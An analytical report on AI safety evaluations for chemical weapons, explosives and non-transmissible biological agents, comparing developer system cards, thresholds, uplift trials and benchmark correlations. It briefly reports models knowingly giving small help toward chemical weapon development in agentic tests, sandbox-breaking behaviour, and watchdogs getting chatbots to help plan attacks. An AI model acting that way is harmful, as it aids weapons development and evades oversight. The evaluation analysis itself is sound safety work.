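# Separate AI safety evaluations for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and non-transmissible biological agents

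## The three kinds of weapon and the tests applied to AI models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry and biology, and some of what they can explain would help someone make a weapon. Developers and government institutes therefore test the models for such help. Their most detailed tests concern viruses that could start a pandemic. Hersman and Nelson (2026) object to this emphasis in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME magazine. They write that pandemic viruses are "not an adequate proxy for other threats", meaning that test results for these viruses are not enough to judge the risk from other weapons. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not pass from person to person.

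*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda for RAND, an American policy institute. *Report launch* (Nelson and Rose) presents a study of AI and biological weapons for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

The essay's main argument is that making and using a nerve agent such as sarin involves different technical steps from making and using a virus, so a test built around the virus doesn't cover the nerve agent. It also argues that the field has focused on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglected states and organised groups. It adds that a person who explores a chemical or explosive attack with an AI system today may be rehearsing for a biological one, which a safety system that looks only for pandemic risks would miss. That last point bears more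 on how companies monitor their users than on how they test their models. The essay is an opinion piece with no test results, so only argument supports its claim that different techniques need different tests.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the global ban on chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, lists large language models among the tools that people could use, deliberately or not, in ways that undermine the ban.

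### Where each class begins and ends

A chemical weapon harms through toxicity. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently injure people or animals by its chemical action on life processes. Any such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose that the treaty permits, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The treaty's three schedules list particular chemicals, but the ban also covers many that are not listed.

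Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and industry uses it all over the world, yet attackers have used it as a weapon, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out. When inspectors investigated the attack on Douma, in Syria, people kept asking whether chlorine was really a chemical weapon. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* answers that it is if someone releases it to cause harm. The legality of tear gas also depends on how it is used, since police may lawfully use it but the convention bans it as a method of warfare.

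Defining chemical weapons by intent makes sense in law because it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But it makes AI tests harder to design, because evaluators can't tell intent from a question about chemistry. A swimming-pool attendant and a poisoner might type the same sentence about chlorine. A test limited to the scheduled chemicals would miss some chemical weapons, while one that covered every toxic industrial chemical would include a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

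An improvised explosive usually means a device that someone builds outside any military or commercial factory and that harms by blast, heat and flying fragments. Although an explosion is a chemical reaction, explosives are not classed as chemical weapons because of how they cause harm. According to Reaching Critical Will's *chemical weapons*, a disarmament group's fact sheet, napalm and phosphorus fall outside the chemical class because they act mainly through heat. The same reasoning excludes explosives. But a munition designed to release a poison is a chemical weapon, whatever else it contains.

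Explosives have also long been treated separately because they fall outside the United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction. A UN commission drew up that definition in 1948, and it covered atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021). It did not list conventional explosives. The acronym CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, covers much the same list. Some bodies add an E for explosives, but a company that promises to test for CBRN risks has not promised to test for risks from conventional explosives.

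A 1970 report for the World Health Organization, which Tuzmukhamedov quotes, described biological agents as those that depend for their effects on multiplying inside the victim. Pandemic viruses also spread from person to person, unlike non-transmissible agents. The standard example of a non-transmissible agent is the bacterium that causes anthrax, which grows in an infected person's body but usually does not spread to others.

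The words "as a rule" matter because an agent classed as non-transmissible may occasionally spread between people. A CDC page, now in a web archive, described person-to-person transmission of anthrax as "extremely unlikely", with reports only for the skin form, in which fluid from sores may carry the infection. State of Maine's *Anthrax*, a page for the general public, states flatly that anthrax is not contagious between people. That is good advice for the public, but a definition that admitted only agents with no recorded case of spread would exclude anthrax because of a handful of skin infections and group it with pandemic influenza. It is better to define a non-transmissible agent as one that does not spread *readily* between people, and to accept that the line is a matter of degree.

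Toxins are harder to place. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, such as ricin, from the castor bean plant. It is not alive and cannot reproduce. The OPCW treats toxins as both chemical and biological weapons, and ricin is one of two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists by name. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including synthetic copies of natural toxins (the article is reprinted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, or UNODA). Tuzmukhamedov observes that laboratory synthesis brings toxins closer to chemical weapons.

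Overlap causes more trouble between test suites than between treaties, which can both forbid the same act without weakening the ban. If the chemical and biological teams each assume the other is covering toxins, nobody tests for them. If both teams cover them, a single capability appears twice in the results and looks like two. The practical course is to group toxins with the non-transmissible biological agents, because neither is contagious, and to have chemists contribute to that part of the suite.

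The question of whether to treat these weapons together or separately predates AI. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, after Poland suggested adding biological methods to a proposal that had covered only gases. According to Tuzmukhamedov, the link between the two had become an obstacle to a fuller ban by the late 1960s. Negotiators agreed in 1971 to deal with biological and toxin weapons first, and a separate chemical treaty followed.

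### Why transmission matters

Chemical weapons, explosives and toxins harm only the people they reach directly, and the same is very nearly true of anthrax. A transmissible agent also spreads from the people first infected to others who were not exposed to the release.

A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose that a release infects N people and that each infected person infects R others on average. The next round of infection adds N × R cases, the round after that N × R², and after n rounds the total is

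N × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ).

For a toxin, R is zero and the total stays at N. For an organism that rarely spreads, with an R of 0.1 for example, the total never exceeds N ÷ (1 − R), or about 1.11 × N, so ten initial cases become about eleven and the outbreak dies out. With an R of 2, ten initial cases become 20,470 after ten rounds. That last figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real epidemics slow down as people become immune and health authorities step in. The formula shows why agents that spread rarely belong with agents that do not spread, since R needs to be well below 1 but need not be zero.

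The amount released therefore limits the harm from chemical weapons, explosives and non-transmissible agents, but not the harm from a pandemic. UNODA's warning that diseases from biological weapons would cross national borders and could spread quickly around the world applies to contagious diseases. The effects of an anthrax attack would mostly be confined to the area where it happened.

There is a limit to how many people a weapon can harm if it doesn't spread between them, but that limit can be high. Hersman and Nelson put "lesser" in quotation marks when they describe these other threats, which they believe could kill many people and devastate communities. The limit is a reason to test for pandemic viruses first if a developer can run only one set of tests, but it has no bearing on whether the results of those tests also apply to explosives.

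### Capability, safeguards and uplift

In this field, the word "test" refers to several different measurements, and people often quote the result of one as if it came from another.

Suppose a newspaper offers readers an AI helper for its crossword. A *capability* test measures how many old puzzles the helper can solve. The editors have also set up the helper to withhold answers to the prize crossword until the deadline has passed, and a *safeguards* test checks whether readers can get it to reveal them sooner. An *uplift* test measures how much better readers do with the helper than with a dictionary and a search engine.

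Tests of a model's ability, its refusals and how much it helps users can give different results. A highly capable model that always refuses weapons requests gives no help to people who make them. A model that answers every request adds little when a task is easy enough that most people would finish it unaided. A model too weak to complete a hard task may still get a beginner past the step where he would have given up.

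A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that testers usually run such evaluations in biology after a model is trained but before its developer adds safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. Developers compare the results with thresholds, the points at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back.

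Multiple-choice knowledge tests are the easiest to run. A computer can mark them in seconds and repeat them on every new model, which makes models easy to compare. But random guessing scores about 25% when each question has four options, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. Strong models also soon reach the top of such tests, which is called saturation, and evaluators can then no longer use the scores to tell those models apart.

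An open-ended question requires the model to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Specialists then grade the answer, typically against a marking guide. This format is closer to what a user would receive, but grading takes specialists' time and they sometimes disagree. Other open-ended tests have the model write a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models now do better than experts with doctorates on all of these. It gives this milestone in a single line for "Chemistry & biology", which doesn't show whether the result holds for chemistry alone.

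The Forum's own classification has a related limit, because it covers only biology. Its methods would work just as well for chemistry or explosives, but the six stages it describes on a person's way to a weapon are those of a biological threat. Someone would have to draw up equivalent stages for the other classes.

A safeguard evaluation tests the model as the public gets it, with its filters and refusals in place. In automated tests, the tester sends a fixed set of harmful requests and counts the refusals. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and adapt as they go, which finds weaknesses that a fixed list would miss but makes exercises hard to compare. A failure shows that the model gave out something it should have withheld, but not whether the recipient could have found it elsewhere. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, obtained attack-planning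 information from four commercial chatbots in spring 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO acknowledged the value of a controlled comparison but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, either on paper or in a laboratory. One group can use the model, while the other can use only existing tools such as internet search. The uplift is the difference between their results. Random assignment matters because volunteers who chose to use the model might be more able to begin with.

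Such trials come closest to answering the question that matters for policy, but their results are easy to overinterpret. In the crossword example, imagine that 20 readers try a puzzle with the helper and 20 without, and that six finish in the first group (30%) and four in the second (20%). One could report this as an uplift of ten percentage points or, more dramatically, as a success rate 1.5 times as high. But with groups of that size, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 points worse with the helper to about 37 points better, so the result is consistent with the helper being either useless or very good.

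The choice of volunteers also limits what a trial can show. A trial with beginners may provide good evidence about a lone amateur but very little about a state laboratory or an organised group, whose members already have training and colleagues to ask. If Hersman and Nelson are right that such groups get too little attention, trials with novices will not fix that in either chemistry or biology.

Hersman and Nelson open with a demonstration that could easily be mistaken for a measurement of how much a chatbot helps. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, went to brief officials in a building next to the White House. He brought test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson take this as a sign of how fast AI had lowered the barriers to such weapons. They may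 be right, but Casagrande was not a beginner, and nobody in the story tried the same task with a search engine, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed.

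## What AI developers test and report for each kind of weapon

A company that builds large AI models usually sets out its promises about weapons in a safety framework, a policy that lists thresholds and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. With each new model, it then publishes a system card, a long document describing its tests and conclusions. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Both companies put chemical and biological weapons in one category and assess it mostly with biology tests. Neither has a threshold for explosives.

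### One category for two kinds of weapon

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, it partly addresses Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the field thinks too much about lone terrorists.

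OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, has a similar pair of levels. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

A model crosses a joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it helps with either kind, so a developer whose model scores high in biology can assign the rating without testing chemistry. A model that scores low in biology might still be good at chemistry. Chemistry tests therefore matter most when a company concludes that a model is below the threshold.

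Anthropic and OpenAI have each drawn one such conclusion. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same two verdicts for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. The CB-1 and High ratings are both partly precautions. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1.

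### OpenAI judges the category by biology

OpenAI openly uses biology as a proxy for chemistry. Because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, it prioritizes biological evaluations and will "use these as indicators for High and Critical capabilities for the category". Severity is a fair reason to test biology first, but not to treat the results as a proxy for chemical capabilities.

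OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold. It based the pass marks for three of them on how well a strong expert does, and the pass mark for the fourth on the most common expert answers.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published lab procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
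| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Because refusals can hide a model's ability, OpenAI also gives a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is an upper limit on what the model knows. On the tacit-knowledge test, this raises the score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and would have passed two without it. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are saturated and may retire them.

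For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four newer tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, below the mark of 0.60, and it also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to know where to set such marks, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

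All eight tests are biological. This matters little for the High rating, because Astra's biology results were enough to rate the whole category High. The finding that Astra is *not* Critical is less well supported, because it also covers chemical weapons and OpenAI published no chemistry result to support it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also examined Astra before release, but it too assessed biology.

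All the procedures in TroubleshootingBench came from people with doctorates in biological fields, and readers can't tell from the card how a model that does well on them would do with a chemist's problems. Several of OpenAI's tests may still measure general laboratory sense that a chemist also needs, such as working out why an experiment failed.

### Anthropic asks three chemists

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on chemical weapons through red-teaming. Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated it. They generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights only a world-leading expert could offer. A 3 means the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist.

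Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third found it a very weak assistant and scored it 0. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2.

If the first two chemists' verdicts correspond to scores of 3, the chemistry median is 3 and the average is 2. By the median, Mythos 5.1 looked more helpful in chemistry than in biology. I would not put much weight on that, and neither should Anthropic's critics, because with only three raters, one unrepresentative score can move the average by a whole point. The ratings do show that specialists can disagree about chemistry across most of the scale, which is a good reason to consult more of them.

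The rest of Anthropic's evidence is biological. Of its five kinds of automated test, three cover known weapons, two cover new ones, and none involves chemistry. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. It did poorly on a DNA-design test, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the results are a good guide to whether a design would work.

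Anthropic also ran a harmless planning exercise, in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists did only slightly better than teams without them. Anthropic ran no such exercise for chemistry.

In the same card, Anthropic reports an organic chemistry benchmark as a measure of useful ability and names the subject as one of Mythos 5.1's strengths. This benchmark is not a weapons test, but it shows that the company can score chemistry automatically.

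Even so, Anthropic supports its case that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 with some evidence on chemistry, which is more than OpenAI has published for Astra. The red-teamers found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and overconfident plans in the model's responses. They also found that users with expertise tended to catch the model's mistakes, while others carried them forward.

### Smaller models get fewer tests

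Red-teaming by experts is slow and expensive, so companies don't repeat it for every model. In summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it used only automated tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, because the model is not at the frontier. It ran four tests related to CB-1. If these were like the ones for Mythos 5.1, they would all have been about biology, and Anthropic would have rated Haiku 5.5 for chemical weapons without testing it on chemistry.

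A chemistry test could not have made Haiku 5.5's rating any more cautious, because Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 anyway. Anthropic also gives it filters that look for attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The test could still have shown which chemical tasks the model is good at, and so what the filters most need to catch.

Anthropic's most capable models have extra protection, and biology again gets more attention. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic released them on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable, the version for the general public, blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to an older model,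 Claude Opus 5, and does something similar for high-risk cybersecurity tasks. Neither article mentions an equivalent for chemistry research, although the ordinary filters against chemical weapons may still apply.

### What has changed since 2025

The emphasis on biology was even stronger in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its threat models focused on biology. Eight of the section's ten evaluations were biological, including two in virology, and the other two were expert red-teaming. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3.

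One of the eight was a human uplift trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no human uplift trial from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI as of July 2025. That finding is now old, and OpenAI's Astra card refers to earlier uplift studies in the laboratory.

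Chemistry is more prominent in the following cards. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a heading for chemical risks, another for radiological and nuclear risks, and ten sections of biological results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, keeps the heading for chemical risks.

By September 2026, the arrangement had changed again. The Mythos 5.1 card names chemical weapons in both of its thresholds but reports the chemists' ratings in the same section as the biologists'. It no longer has headings for radiological and nuclear risks, though Anthropic may still test for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already recorded a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

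In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on two planning scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are participants' opinions, and people are not very good at judging how they would have managed without a tool they have just used. But the rare-earth scenario suggests that Anthropic has begun to look at technical work beyond the life sciences.

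thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 and objects to how Anthropic decides. The scores rise with each model, the company judges that they are not yet high enough, and it doesn't say what score would have been. The objection applies with more force to chemistry, where there are hardly any scores to begin with.

### A separate heading for chemical weapons

Reflection, which makes open-weight models, has organised its tests differently. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot monitor how people use it or filter their requests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, but none on explosives.

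Separate sections are better than a joint category because readers can see how much evidence there is on chemical weapons, but the separation doesn't by itself make that evidence good.

Beam's headline safety figure is less useful for this purpose. Reflection reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. An average like that can hide a weak category. With ten equally weighted categories, for example, Beam could refuse 95% of requests in nine and only 34% in the tenth, and still average 88.9%. The figure also measures safeguards, not capability, and people who download a model can modify it to refuse less.

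### Coverage by developer and kind of weapon

| Developer, model and date | Chemical | Transmissible biological | Non-transmissible biological | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Joint threshold with biological; ratings from three experts | Joint threshold with chemical; expert ratings and virology tests | Same threshold; no separate test listed | No threshold listed |
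| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Joint threshold with biological; no chemistry test listed | Joint threshold with chemical; virology and general biology tests | Same threshold; no separate test listed | No threshold listed |
| Reflection, Beam, November 2026 | Own section | Section on biological weapons | No separate section | No section |

These three documents do not support any conclusion about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Amazon. Each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding concerned only one kind of test.

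Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a test specifically for non-transmissible agents such as anthrax or ricin. This gap is easy to overlook because "biological" covers these agents, both in law and in the thresholds. Some of OpenAI's questions on laboratory procedures come from microbiologists and may well be relevant to bacteria, but OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for those questions. A model could therefore become much better at helping with bacteria or toxins without this being visible in any published score.

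### Untested, or tested and unpublished

AI developers now sometimes discuss chemical attacks. Anthropic states that it treats its current models as able to help significantly with known chemical or biological weapons. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that, in tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". This is evidence about the models' willingness to help, but not about how much they would increase someone's ability to develop a weapon.

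The criticism is fairer if it is about a lack of detail. When OpenAI rates Astra High in a joint biological and chemical category based on biology tests, the public learns that Astra may help with some weapon in that category, but not whether it would be much help to someone making a chemical weapon.

When a company reports no result, it may have run no test, or it may have run one and not published the result. OpenAI's statement that it gives priority to biological evaluations is compatible with both. Anthropic certainly withholds some material, since its August Risk Report includes a section on what it redacts. There can be good reasons for this, because a detailed account of what a model gets right could help an attacker. But a company could disclose that it had run a chemistry test, and roughly how many people or questions were involved, without publishing any of the content. Anthropic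 discloses about that much in its account of its three chemists, which is far more informative than reporting nothing.

Less information is available about explosives. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes them in its capability thresholds or lists an explosives test among its weapons evaluations. Requests about bombs may still come up when the companies check whether models refuse harmful requests. For example, OpenAI's fixed set of attempts to get past Astra's refusals covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and explosives would most likely fall under violence. But this tests the model's safeguards, so it can't establish whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

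The omission follows from the frameworks' scope. Anthropic focuses on chemical and biological risks with catastrophic consequences, and OpenAI's framework covers new risks of severe harm. A home-made bomb can kill many people and still fall below the level of harm these companies have in mind.

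## Can virus tests stand in for the others?

The argument against using virus tests as a proxy has two premises. The technical work behind each kind of weapon is different, and AI models are better at some of that work than at the rest. If both are true, a model's score on a virus test doesn't show how much it could help with other weapons. Hersman and Nelson argue for the first premise but leave the second unstated. The conclusion needs both, because a model could be equally good at different kinds of work, just as someone who does well in a French exam will probably do well in a German one too.

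Even the first premise is better supported for some weapons than for others. Working on a virus has little in common with working on an explosive beyond careful planning. It has more in common with working on the anthrax bacterium, since microbiologists handle both, although the detailed skills differ. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Making sarin takes different steps from making a virus, as Hersman and Nelson point out, but both can draw on the same skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.

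### What the proxy is for

A developer might use a virus test in three ways. The developer could use the virus score to predict the model's score in another field. They could treat the test as an early warning, which works if models become dangerous with viruses before they become dangerous with anything else. They could also respond to a high score by switching on safeguards against every kind of weapon, whatever the model's other abilities.

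With chemical weapons as the example, there are four possible situations:

| | Model could give serious help with chemical weapons | Model could not |
|---|---|---|
| Virus score above the threshold | Prediction holds. Early warning worked if the virus score crossed first. The trigger works if the safeguards cover chemistry. | Prediction fails. Early warning works if the chemical ability comes later. The trigger brings in chemical safeguards before the model needs them. |
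| Virus score below the threshold | Prediction, early warning and trigger all fail. | Prediction holds, and the model needs no chemical safeguards yet. |

The bottom-left cell is the dangerous one, because the developer sees a reassuring virus score and does nothing about chemistry. The top-right cell, a high virus score with weak chemistry, is a mistake if the developer wanted to predict chemistry ability, but it is what an early warning should look like. Evidence that models are better at virology than at chemistry therefore counts against using virus tests as a prediction and in favour of using them as an early warning.

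### Do the scores rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single underlying factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. The pattern remained after a correction for the passage of time, so general improvement in newer models doesn't fully explain it.

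This is considerable support for using virus tests as a proxy, though less than it first appears. Suppose that models' chemistry scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. Guessing the average for a model would then typically be wrong by 10 points. Using a virus score that correlates with chemistry at 0.73 reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 6.8 points. An error of that size can still easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

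A correlation across hundreds of models also owes much to the gap between weak models and strong ones. Companies have to make threshold decisions about a few strong models whose scores lie closer together. The usual formula for a narrower range is

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the original correlation and u is the new spread of scores divided by the old. If the strong models' scores spread only a third as widely, 0.73 drops to about 0.34, and the virus score becomes a poor guide.

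After removing the general factor, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found one cluster of reasoning tests and another of tests on carrying out procedures. Models that did better than expected on one cluster tended to do worse than expected on the other. The finding is suggestive at best, because the main analysis had only 19 models and the method tends to produce some opposition of this kind. It may still matter here, since a person trying to make a weapon would need to carry out procedures as well as reason.

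*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that good results in law, mathematics and coding fit the idea that a model has one general ability, but fit several narrower explanations equally well, such as that the model does well whenever the question format is familiar. Adding more subjects doesn't settle which explanation is right, and an evaluator who wants to extend a result to a new field needs evidence for that extension. For the virus proxy, this could mean giving virus and chemistry tests to a series of models, working out the relationship from the older ones and checking whether it predicts the newer ones' scores. OpenAI relies on this kind of extension for GPT-6 Astra, but its system card has no chemistry score to check it against.

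A few developers have published virus and chemistry scores side by side. They test chemistry with part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test, and virology with the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The scores below come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026).

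| Model | Source | WMDP chemistry | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 76.5% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 73.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta | 65.9% | 25.7% |
| Code World Model | Meta | 64.6% | 23.8% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Krishna and colleagues | 63% | 15% |
| Nova Premier | Krishna and colleagues | 66% | 30% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Krishna and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Beam | *Beam Model Technical Report* | 62.4% | 52% |

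The testers did not all use the same version of the virology test, so it is safest to compare scores from the same source. Meta's four models rank in nearly the same order on the virology and chemistry tests, which supports using virology as a proxy for chemistry. But Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are about level in chemistry, given margins of error of more than four points, while gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead in virology. Virology scores alone would have suggested a difference in chemistry that the chemistry scores don't show.

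Amazon's models improved at virology and chemistry at different times. Between Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier, the virology score doubled and the chemistry score rose by three points. Between Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, chemistry rose by five points and virology stayed flat. But the chemistry test has only 408 questions, so a five-point difference between two models could be chance.

Beam is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It tied for third in virology among 13 open models and came first on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but its chemistry score was well below the best score of 78.2%. A virology answer earns credit only if the model picks every correct statement and no wrong ones, whereas each WMDP question has one right answer. This difference makes the raw percentages hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why Beam did so much better against its rivals in virology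 than in chemistry.

Beam was uneven within biology as well. It came eighth in molecular biology and eleventh on a DNA-design task, and its first place on the pathogen test was partly luck, since the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. If scores on virus questions don't reliably predict performance in other areas of biology, they are unlikely to predict it in chemistry.

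These results show that virus scores are somewhat informative about chemistry, but not enough to decide whether a model is below a chemical threshold. Meta nevertheless judged the Code World Model's chemical and biological risk together, and the 408 WMDP questions were its only chemistry test. None of the three reports includes a test of explosives capability, so they cannot show whether virus scores predict it.

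### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Question-and-answer scores don't show whether a model would help anyone. Amazon and an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights, tried to measure that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Of the ten earlier studies it lists for comparison, nine dealt only or mainly with biology, which is one reason direct evidence on whether virus tests can stand in for the others is so scarce.

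The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got usable plans from 527. (The group sizes in their table add up to 531, and they don't explain the difference.) Most participants knew a little of the relevant science. For the chemical exercise, these participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have completed a degree in it. Each participant played an imaginary attacker and wrote a plan for a scenario the researchers supplied, but nobody carried out any part of a plan.

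In each field, the researchers formed three groups:

- The crossover group planned for a day with internet search but no model, then came back for a second day to revise their plans with the model.
- The control group had only internet search and took part only on the first day.
- The treatment group had the model from the start and also took part only on the first day.

This let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift. To see whether the model helped people create a plan from scratch, they compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model. To see whether it helped people improve a plan, they compared the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's first drafts.

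The comparison of revised plans lacks a control group that revised without the model. People usually improve a piece of work when they return to it for another four hours, so some of the improvement that the study attributes to the model may come from the extra time spent revising.

Sixty-seven experts reviewed the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in how attackers operate scored each plan on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and the chance of success. When their scores differed too much, the researchers brought in another expert.

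Gupta and colleagues count an uplift as material only if at least one score meets two conditions. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of scores compared, and it must be at least 10% of the scale, which is ten percentage points for an estimated probability. Both conditions must hold for plans that people created with the model and for plans that they revised with it.

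| Field | Participants | Plans made or revised with the model | Expert-level ratings | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 91 | 26% | No |

In the chemical tests, experts rated the model's guidance at least as highly as teaching from someone with a relevant doctorate in 69% of cases, but the model gave no material uplift. These results are compatible because the expert rating has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Even excellent teaching adds little if a search engine leads to material that is good enough, or if the student can't put the teaching to use.

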